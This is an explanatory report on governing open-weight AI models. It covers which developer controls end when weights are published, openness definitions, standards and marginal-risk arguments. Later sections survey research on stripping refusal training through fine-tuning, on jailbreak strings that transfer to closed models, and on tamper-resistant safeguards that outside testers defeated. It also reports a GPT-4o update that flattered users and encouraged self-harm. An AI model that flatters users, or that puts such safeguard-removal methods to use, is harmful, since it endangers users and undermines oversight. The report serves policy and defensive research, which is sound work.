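# Governing Open-Weight AI Models and the Role of Technical Standards

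## What open weights are and which controls end when they are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface, as Anthropic does with Claude.

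Publishing a model's weights has benefits, including cheaper research and private use on one's own machines. It also permanently removes most of the developer's means of detecting and stopping misuse. Governing such models therefore means working out which controls remain after publication and who holds them. Technical standards, which are voluntary documents that set out agreed requirements and test methods, matter because many separate parties hold the remaining controls.

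### Weights, fine-tuning and hosted access

The models in question are mostly foundation models: large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. One can write such a model as a function:

y = f(x; w)

Here x is the input, such as a question, and y is the output, such as an answer. The letter f stands for the architecture, the fixed sequence of calculations that turns x into y, and w stands for the weights, the numbers used in those calculations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. Training software runs the model on a vast number of examples and adjusts each weight slightly to make the output less wrong. The finished weights encode what the model has learned, according to a 2024 report on widely available weights by the NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the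 US Department of Commerce.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which changes its weights from w to w′. A company might fine-tune a model on legal drafting or a minority language, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to answer requests that the original refused. The NTIA noted that fine-tuning usually takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. Other ways of changing a model, such as merging it with another or storing its weights at lower precision, need no new data. The result of any of these methods is a derivative model, and whoever makes it and then uses or republishes it is a downstream modifier. Tampering is a narrower term for changes to a model's weights or internal activity that alter its safeguards, meaning any measures against harmful use.

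With hosted access, the user sends x to the provider's servers and gets y back, but never receives w. This exchange often goes through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Some providers also sell fine-tuning this way, with the customer uploading data and the provider computing and keeping w′. The provider can therefore place any checks it likes between the user and the model. Once the weights are published, those checks are left to whoever runs the model.

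### The range from closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) uses a finer scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model, as with Google's Flamingo. Midjourney gives access only through its own application, Anthropic also offers an API, and OpenAI adds fine-tuning through the API for GPT-5. At the more open levels, the developer publishes the weights. Meta (Llama 4) and DeepSeek (R1) released little else, while the BigScience research group released BLOOM with data and code but limited how it could be used. A fully open release includes the weights, data and code, with no limits on use. A model is "open-weight" if the public can download its weights, whatever else the developer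 withholds.

Developers can also move a model along this range through a staged release, in which they gradually widen access and gather evidence at each stage, possibly ending in open weights. In a gated download, they give the weights only to applicants they approve. Solaiman considered gates a real but unreliable barrier, because researchers share files within their own circles. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days into the hosted stage. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, drew the same lesson from Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta intended only for approved users.

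### Why open-weight does not mean open-source

Companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only its weights. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, set a stricter test in its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024. Under version 1.0, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply three things:

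- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item does not require the training data itself. A developer may withhold data it cannot lawfully share if it describes the data, where they came from and how it selected and filtered them. The same test applies to individual components, so "open source weights" must come with the code and data information behind them. A release fails the test if it contains only weights, however permissive the licence, or if its licence forbids certain uses. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open-source offices, gave Llama, Mixtral and IBM's Granite as examples that do not comply.

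The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, defined degrees of openness. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a model's development and sorts them into three classes. Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short documents describing the model and its data. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them and intermediate versions of the weights.

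The framework grades only completeness. It treats openness as a yes-or-no property of each component's licence, and a single restrictive licence on a required component disqualifies the release. White and colleagues therefore counted GPT-J, which its makers released under a standard open-source licence, as open, and BLOOM as only "source-available"; Solaiman had placed both at the fully open end. Le Hors (2026) kept the same rule in *MOT*, a presentation of the framework's rating tool.

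In a checklist that accompanies its definition, the Open Source Initiative describes its requirements as a threshold applied to the framework's classes. The threshold does not match any one class, because the definition requires data-processing code, which appears only in Class I, but not the datasets that Class I also requires.

Both instruments measure what outsiders can learn from a release and lawfully do with it, not how dangerous the model is. Neither affects the developer's loss of technical control. A developer that publishes weights under a restrictive licence, without data or code, gives up the same technical controls as one that publishes everything. It keeps a legal claim against people who break the licence, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found such claims hard to enforce.

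### A provider's controls, one by one

A provider that runs a model for its users can ask who they are and what they want before granting access, and can reserve the riskiest functions for customers it has checked. A developer that publishes the weights cannot vet users this way, because they don't have to apply to it for access. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that vetting then falls to the companies that deploy the model and to the platforms where people download weights, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope. A platform can check the people who download from it, but any of them can then pass the file on to others it has not checked.

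The provider of a hosted model can monitor its use because every request passes through the provider's servers, where staff and software can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to an account. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where a published model may run: the user's own hardware, rented general-purpose cloud servers, and companies such as Together that run models for customers. By default, the developer can't see how the model is used in any of them. Companies like Together know which models their customers use, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but it still couldn't see use on people's own hardware.

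Filters are separate programs that screen prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes switching them off as trivial for anyone who holds the model. The UK AI Security Institute (2025), in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, says filters still prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give product builders a starting point. A local user can also leave out the labels that mark output as AI-generated.

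Rate limits cap how many requests an account may send in a given time, which slows misuse that depends on volume, such as spam. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines are limited only by their hardware. That is a serious constraint for the largest models, because few people own the equipment to run them. The NTIA pointed out that large or heavily used models are also more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is an operator who can be sent a legal demand to take them down. Account bans also stop working once the weights are published, because nobody needs an account to run a downloaded copy.

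The contrast between hosted and open-weight models is clearest in updates and withdrawal. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which removed the faulty one from its service. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If a similar fault were found in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask everyone to switch, but it could not make them.

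A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Bengio and colleagues regard removing the weights from the main platforms as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though motivated people can still find a copy elsewhere. Some developers give up even this control. The French company Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

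Refusal training, by contrast, changes w itself. The developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests, and every copy keeps that behavior. But anyone who modifies a copy downstream can train the behavior away, often with little effort. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a safeguard by tampering, and on their view a developer can only try to increase it.

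Before training, a developer can also remove hazardous material, such as information on dangerous pathogens, from the data. Tse and colleagues count this among the most durable measures because someone who modifies the model cannot restore a capability it never acquired. That person can still try to teach the model the capability or supply the missing facts in the prompt.

| Control | What the provider does with a hosted model | What remains once the weights are public |
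|---|---|---|
| **Survives in each copy until someone changes it** | | |
| Training-data choices | Leaves hazardous material out before training | The gap in knowledge; a modifier must fill it |
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | The habit of refusing; a modifier can train it away |
| **Survives only if others cooperate** | | |
| Input and output filters | Screens prompts and answers on its servers | Protection wherever the operator leaves the filters on |
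| Monitoring | Logs requests and investigates abuse | What companies running the model choose to observe and share |
| Updates | Replaces the model for everyone at once | A new file that users may ignore |
| **Ends** | | |
| Vetting users | Checks people before granting access | Checks by single platforms, which users can avoid |
| Rate limits | Caps requests per account | Only the limits of the user's hardware |
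| Bans | Closes the account | Nothing on a copy that the user runs |
| Withdrawal | Switches the model off | Fewer places to download it; existing copies stay |

The last two groups of controls differ in purpose. Monitoring still partly works when cooperation is partial, and a filter protects the users of any product that includes it. Vetting, rate limits and bans are meant to restrain people who do not want to cooperate, and those people can use their copy of the model elsewhere.

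### How hosted models lose control as well

These controls can fail even when a provider hosts the model. Users of closed models write jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, and share them online. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, also cite an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used the provider's fine-tuning service to strip refusal training from GPT-4, a closed model. Toh and Jain argue that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke the result, whereas nobody can do either with open weights.

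That holds only if the provider monitors how its model is used. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024), a statement by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, observed that monitoring practices were immature, uneven and opaque, and that it was hard to tell how often the theoretical safety advantage of closed models materialised. A carelessly run hosted model may be no better guarded than an open-weight model with good filters and a conscientious operator. Hosted and open-weight models therefore differ in degree on refusals, filters and monitoring.

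A developer that publishes a model's weights completely loses the ability to recall the model. A provider that hosts its model and keeps the weights private can patch or suspend it the same day it learns of a jailbreak, even if it was negligent until then. The provider loses that ability only if someone steals the weights, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

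### What a technical standard is and how it gains force

A technical standard is an agreed document that specifies requirements, test methods or terms. It might set the size of a screw thread or describe how an organisation should manage a risk. Committees of experts from companies, governments, universities and civil society usually draft standards, and the members of the standards body vote on the text.

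Several organizations write standards relevant to AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national member bodies and run a joint committee on AI. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts and write standards at the request of the European Commission and others. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, publishes its own standards.

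China's National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) drafts national cybersecurity standards. Tse and colleagues cite TC260's advice that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules for open models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, develops measurement methods and publishes guidance such as its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

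The Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation are not part of this formal system, but their work can contribute to it. Le Hors reported in May 2026 that the Linux Foundation group behind the Model Openness Framework was contributing to ISO 42003, a developers' handbook that accompanies the AI management standard ISO 42001.

A standard binds nobody by itself, and law is one way to give it force. In the European Union, the Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC for a standard that spells out a legal duty. Once the Commission lists the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the duties it covers. A company may comply in another way, but then has to prove that it meets those duties. Chinese law goes further and makes some standards mandatory. These carry the prefix GB, while recommended standards carry GB/T.

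Buyers can enforce a standard by purchasing only from suppliers that meet it. US federal agencies that protect sensitive data with encryption must use products tested against a NIST standard, so a supplier that ignores the standard loses those sales. Private buyers can do the same on a smaller scale through contracts. For example, a bank can require its AI supplier to hold an ISO 42001 certificate and can sue or leave if the certificate lapses.

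All three routes need a party that a regulator, a buyer or a business partner can identify. Before publication, that party can be the developer. Afterwards, it can still be a hosting platform or a company that builds products on the model. Someone running a modified copy on a private machine has signed no contract and sells nothing to a government. Criminal law still applies to what that person does with the model, but a standard has little influence over them.

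## Arguments about marginal risk and irreversible release

Published weights cannot be recalled, and researchers disagree about whether this is reason enough to keep some models closed. Some argue that developers should therefore hold back the most capable models until they know more about them. Others focus on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. They argue that a worrying capability does not justify restriction if people can easily get it elsewhere.

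### The case for caution

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the risks of publishing some models they expected soon could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not publish the weights of those models, "at least not initially". They were concerned that such models might help non-experts obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They accepted that openness had so far brought net benefits for most software and AI, and that the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the most extreme risks.

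They argue in part that open weights make misuse easy and cheap. Anyone could disable the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but only 0.2 to 6 cents to run on a 750-word prompt. An attacker looking for one flaw in a critical system might need only a few such runs. Open weights can also help attackers bypass the safeguards of closed models. Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model, Vicuna, to compute strings of characters that made those models comply with harmful requests, and the method also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

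Defenders can study an open model too, so the outcome depends on which side gains more. Seger and colleagues took their analysis of this from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe, who identified five factors:

- whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge without publication;
- how well each side can understand and apply it;
- how many more people would work on defences after publication;
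- whether an effective fix exists;
- how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

Publishing ordinary software usually favours defenders, because attackers would probably find the flaws anyway, a patch usually removes a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. With a foundation model, developers may not know what causes a fault, and their fixes are often partial. Users also have a reason to refuse safety updates, which often remove something the model could do before. Seger and colleagues concluded that publishing highly capable models would probably favour attackers more than publishing software does, but they called this tentative and expected the balance to vary by model and use.

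The words "at least not initially" matter because a developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, but cannot reverse publication. During the delay, the developer can watch how people misuse the hosted model, and others can prepare defences. Seger and colleagues recommended a staged release for this purpose. They argued that a developer that has to add many safeguards between stages should expect misuse of an open version, because users could remove those safeguards. They also acknowledged that waiting may let competitors take the market and delays access for people who would benefit from the open model.

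### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues objected that studies of misuse often showed only that a model could help someone do harm. An open language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so can the internet. To show that publishing a model raises the risk, a researcher has to compare the world with the open model to the world without it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness at Columbia University, records two comparisons that some of the same researchers had already proposed, one with closed models and one with older technologies. The choice of comparison matters because an open model may add little to what closed models offer but a lot to what a search engine offers.

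Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step method from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. They tried the method on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources | Hackers, from individuals to state-sponsored groups, search code for weaknesses | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
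| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long had free automated tools | People used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe the defences without open models | Layered security, early patching, rewards for reporting flaws | Online platforms remove known images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Give evidence of what open models add | No known case of successful malicious use | Users can fine-tune a model to depict a chosen person, and non-experts can then use it; victims have suffered documented harm |
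| 5. Judge how easily society can defend against the addition | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Many models run on a phone or laptop, so containing them is not feasible; platforms can remove specialised models and images |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them | People go on misusing models already released, and can share images on small or encrypted services |
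| **Marginal risk in February 2024** | **Low** | **Considerable** |

Nobody can recall the weights in either case, but the two results differ. Irreversibility makes a harmful release worse, but it does not show that a release is harmful.

The result on software flaws also depends on the tools available at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents that find previously unknown flaws, including Google's Big Sleep, which reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. An assessor repeating the exercise now would have to start from much stronger tools for both attackers and defenders. The result would then depend more on the assumption in step 6 that defenders keep the better tools and use them.

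### What was missing from the misuse studies

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, against the six steps. They judged six of the studies incomplete.

A study of spear-phishing, fraudulent email written for a particular target, showed that language models could write the messages cheaply, but it did not examine how well the protections in email services and operating systems would stop them. A disinformation study measured the savings from automated writing but left out the cost of distributing the material, such as by running fake accounts that platforms do not detect. A biosecurity study found that a model could provide information about pandemic pathogens but did not compare this with what people could find online. Kapoor and colleagues also cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the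 internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed how one of the seven papers, by Seger and colleagues, treated cyberattacks. They found that it described creating malware in broad terms, did not identify the attackers, and gave no evidence that open models had contributed to real incidents.

An incomplete study is equally weak evidence of added risk and of safety. Kapoor and colleagues said that the gaps did not make the earlier analyses wrong. Some of those analyses also had a different purpose. Seger and colleagues, for example, were arguing about future models, for which data on real incidents could not yet exist.

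Kapoor and colleagues named three limits of their method. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, so it cannot by itself determine whether to publish. It does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It can show that a developer, a hosting platform and a social network need to act together, but it cannot make them do so. The argument from irreversibility can still apply because of the second limit, since one reason to wait is to discover unforeseen dangers.

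### What openness is good for

Both sides accept that openness has benefits but disagree about how many of them require published weights. Kapoor and colleagues assessed several of these benefits, and the NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report for the US president, added others.

Outside researchers, auditors and journalists can test an open model without the developer's permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find harmful flaws. But the weights alone do not show what was in the training data, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model did well on a test because it had seen the answers. Seger and colleagues proposed giving vetted auditors access instead of releasing weights openly. They admitted that a developer could then pick lenient auditors, or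 steer research by deciding what access to grant.

Some research needs the weights themselves, such as interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. Open weights also let scientists repeat an experiment years later, which is harder with hosted models because companies regularly retire them. Seger and colleagues replied that many academics lack the computers to run the largest models, and that other research, including much testing, needs only hosted access.

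**Competition.** Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. A start-up that builds on such a model avoids that expense. The NTIA expected more competition among products built on open models, but little change among the companies that train the most advanced models, since few can afford the computing power. Seger and colleagues pointed out that openness can also strengthen a large developer, which can absorb outsiders' improvements into its own products and recruit people who already know its models.

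The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model will and will not do. Kapoor and colleagues value open weights partly because they let other people make different choices, for instance to suit a different language or culture. People who can change a model's behaviour in this way can also remove its safeguards.

A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential records to an outside company. This level of privacy is hard to match with a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

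**Defence.** Security teams can adapt an open model to their own systems and use it on sensitive data. The NTIA gave the example of Security-BERT, a fine-tuned open model that detects cyber threats while preserving privacy. Teams that test an organisation's defences by imitating attackers also need tools as good as the attackers'. The NTIA added that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, so less of this benefit depends on publication.

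### Why the NTIA neither restricted open weights nor ruled it out

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a report on the risks and benefits of widely available weights. The NTIA received 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024. It counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater for models with widely available weights than for comparable closed models.
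2. It is greater for these models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

The third condition reflects the fact that a release cannot be undone. A restriction works best on weights that nobody has yet published, so the NTIA asked what the next release would add. It also warned against treating the test as permission to distribute an unsafe system because others already exist.

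The NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and restrict access or take other measures if a risk crossed them. It also argued that a ban at the time would have cut off much of the evidence needed to judge whether restrictions were warranted.

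The NTIA itself described a weakness in this approach. Most research examines models already on the market, so researchers may be able to prove that a capability is dangerous only after a developer has released a model that has it. The NTIA proposed monitoring the leading closed models, since open models tend to reach similar capabilities within months or years. This gives the government useful warning only if it can test the closed models and act in time, and the NTIA judged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

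The report's scope also excluded the models people use to make sexual images without consent. The executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and the NTIA worked with a threshold of 10 billion, both well above the size of these models. A policy limited to the largest models would therefore not cover the ones involved in the misuse for which Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk.

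### Where the International AI Safety Report stands

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a position between general openness and general restriction. It finds that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of publishing the weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. To avoid catastrophic harm, it advises developers to test every open-weight model before release as they would a closed model, and to run further tests that account for users removing the model's protections.

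It presents marginal risk as one approach to that assessment and lists two difficulties. The effect of a release depends on how people use the model afterwards, which is hard to estimate. A series of releases can also raise the total risk substantially, even if each one adds an acceptable amount.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes models that might enable severe misuse if their weights were open, even with safeguards, from models that might pose major risks however the developer deployed them. Keeping the weights private addresses the first danger. For the second, a developer may also need to restrict hosted access, or not deploy the model at all.

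### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the arguments fit together. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a hidden dangerous capability that would cause 1 unit of harm a month. If the model is hosted, the provider notices the problem and withdraws it after 2 months, so the expected harm is 0.05 × 1 × 2 = 0.1 units. If the weights are open, copies remain harmful for 24 months, until adequate defences are in place, so the expected harm is 0.05 × 1 × 24 = 1.2 units.

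Open release is twelve times worse only because it is irreversible, which makes the harm last twelve times longer. This ratio does not depend on the chance of the capability or the amount of harm per month.

Now suppose that 90% of the harm would have happened anyway, because people could have used existing models. The marginal harm of open release is then:

marginal harm = chance × monthly harm × months × (1 − share that would have happened anyway)

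= 0.05 × 1 × 24 × 0.1 = 0.12 units

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Marginal harm of open release |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| The chance of the capability is 10% | 0.24 |
| Copies stay harmful for 12 months | 0.06 |
| 99% of the harm would have happened anyway | 0.012 |
| 50% would have happened anyway | 0.60 |
| None would have happened anyway | 1.20 |

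The estimate of marginal harm depends heavily on the share of harm that would have happened anyway. Lowering that share from 99% to zero multiplies the estimate by a hundred. Even a small error matters when the share is high, since the estimate doubles if the share is 80% instead of 90%.

A high share is also least plausible in the case that worries Seger and colleagues. If the hidden capability is new, people cannot get it from existing models, so the share may be close to zero. The share rises if a competitor soon publishes an equally capable model. If that happens after 6 months, only the first 6 of the 24 months count as marginal, and the harm is 0.3 units.

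The same numbers can be used to judge whether delaying release is worthwhile. Suppose the developer hosts the model for 2 months before publishing it, and that this trial always reveals the capability if it exists. With the 90% share applied to both cases, the expected marginal harm falls from 0.12 to 0.01 units. The delay is worthwhile if 2 months of openness would have brought less than 0.11 units of benefit. If none of the harm would have happened anyway, that threshold rises to 1.1 units. A trial that catches the capability only half the time reduces expected harm by half as much. Such misses are a realistic worry if the capability appears only after fine-tuning.

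### Do small increases add up?

An assessor who looks at one release at a time can approve a large increase in risk without noticing. If each release is 3% riskier than the last, the increases compound to about 34% after ten releases, and the risk doubles after about 24.

The problem arises because each published model joins the baseline against which the assessor compares the next one. The NTIA's third condition works this way. This comparison suits a decision about a single release, because keeping the next model closed does not reduce the risk from earlier ones, but it does not measure the total increase in risk. An assessor can measure that by also comparing each release with the risk on a fixed date. If the limit were 10% above the risk on that date, the fourth release in the example would exceed it.

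The calculation assumes that nothing reduces the risk between releases. If better defences cut the risk by 3% each time, the total would stay almost level. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues included future defences in their fifth step. Closed models can also add to the total, but only until their providers withdraw them.

Supporters of openness also reply that restriction has cumulative effects too. If governments stop each new model from becoming public, a few companies keep the most capable systems and decide who may use them. Seger and colleagues shared the concern about concentrated power but doubted that open weights would solve it, since the same companies would still own the computing power needed to train the next model. They preferred regulation and public participation in the companies' decisions. But these take time to establish, and a restriction could concentrate power before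 they are in place.

Restriction can also weaken defenders. A determined attacker may use a leaked model or one published abroad, while a hospital's security team follows the rules and has no access to it. The NTIA noted that if other countries keep publishing capable models, the risks will persist whatever the United States does, and that restrictions might move investment and talent to those countries. Foreign releases raise the share of harm that would have happened anyway, so a restriction by one country prevents less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the wide spread of open models as inevitable and calls for society to become more resilient to their risks.

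These replies are strongest against broad and lasting restrictions. They are weaker against a delay of a few months for a model well ahead of anything already public, because defenders lose little they already had and no equivalent is available elsewhere. The NTIA likewise thought that restrictions on particular classes of model might have fewer drawbacks than broad ones. Choosing those classes requires an estimate of how much harm would happen without the release, but in 2026 Casper and colleagues still described the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

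## Experiments on whether safeguards survive modification

To measure tamper resistance, the effort it takes to undo a safeguard, researchers fine-tune a protected model on material meant to remove the safeguard and record how much fine-tuning it takes before the model performs like an unprotected one. The attack budget is the most fine-tuning they allow, measured in steps (one step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples), tokens (the word fragments a model reads) or the price of computing time.

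### Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Refusal training can fail even when nobody is attacking the model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular datasets of everyday instructions, making one pass through each. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst score.

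| Dataset | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% → 18.8% | Not applicable |

The researchers suggested that a model may lose some of its earlier training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its training to refuse. Adding 500 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. A company that adapts a model into a school tutor could therefore weaken its refusals without meaning to, and would find out only by testing the adapted model.

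Deliberate attacks did far more damage. With ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 of fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with nearly any harmful instruction.

### Training a model to resist tampering

In response, researchers tried to build safeguards that fine-tuning could not easily remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR. The developer first suppresses the model's hazardous knowledge, then repeatedly simulates attacks on it and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve less. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights w that minimise:

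a × E[H(attack(w))] + b × R(w)

Here attack(w) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over many such attacks. H is low when the attacked model's predictions on hazardous topics are close to random. R rises as the model loses ordinary abilities, and a and b set the balance between the two goals.

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with limited computing power, enough for perhaps 500 training steps. They reasoned that someone who could afford a large share of the original training cost could train an unprotected model instead. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for the dangerous details. In tests with up to 26 kinds of attack, they reported that the safeguards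 withstood hundreds of training steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then tested how far such results depended on the set-up. They used the published TAR model, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose claimed resistance to fine-tuning had by then grown to 5,000 steps. They also tested a model protected by RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

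The retest first ran each original attack five times on the original software, with the training examples shuffled and no other changes. In two of the RepNoise settings, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama 2. In the original TAR results, scores on the biology questions ranged from chance to about 45%. In the retest, the model scored above 60% after the most successful run of each of three attacks, close to its score before TAR.

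Both defences also did worse when Qi and colleagues used widely available training software instead of the developers' own. Even without fine-tuning, an early version of TAR scored 25% on the biology questions in the standard format but over 45% in a chat format, so the model still had knowledge that the standard test had missed.

A later version of TAR fixed the problem with the chat format, but the model performed much worse on ordinary tasks. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, it scored 55.0%, compared with 65.7%. It also often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

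Qi and colleagues recommended that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard withstands, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They added that a safeguard too weak to stop a determined attacker may still be useful if it survives ordinary fine-tuning by well-meaning users.

### Unlearning fails when attackers search widely

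TAR and RepNoise build on unlearning, which is further training to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Results from 2026 repeat the pattern Qi and colleagues found. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. To make results comparable, it introduces a common toolkit and uses it to run nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, searching over training settings for each combination of attack and model.

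Searching over attack settings matters because a defence can look strong when the tester has chosen poor ones. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes tests of several well-known unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 255 biology questions held back from the fine-tuning data. No method prevented the model from relearning the material once the researchers had tried enough settings.

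*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a newer protection method, tested on Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion weights. On its measure of unlearning, where higher is better, the protected model stayed at 0.74 after three passes through the attack data, while a model with ordinary unlearning fell to 0.49. With 60 attack examples, the scores were 0.64 and 0.37. Both attacks were small, and earlier claims failed in outsiders' tests, so this result should count as provisional until someone else has searched for a stronger attack.

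### Why removal before training works differently

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text and acquires most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers use much less data to shape how the model responds. Refusal training and unlearning both happen in post-training, when the hazardous knowledge is already in the weights.

If a model's pretraining text explained how a certain virus spreads, its weights hold that information. Refusal training teaches the model to decline questions about the virus but leaves the information in place. Unlearning disrupts the calculations that produce correct answers, but usually leaves enough behind for them to recover quickly. An attacker therefore only has to reverse a small change, rather than teach the model virology.

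In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes virology texts before training the model. An attacker then has to find suitable texts and train the model on them, which takes more work the more the model has to learn.

Two experiments support this explanation. In one, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of on texts about biological threats. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Models trained on filtered data did not improve on the biothreat questions. The WikiText fine-tuning was not meant to teach models about biological threats, so the recovered answers most likely came from knowledge still in the weights.

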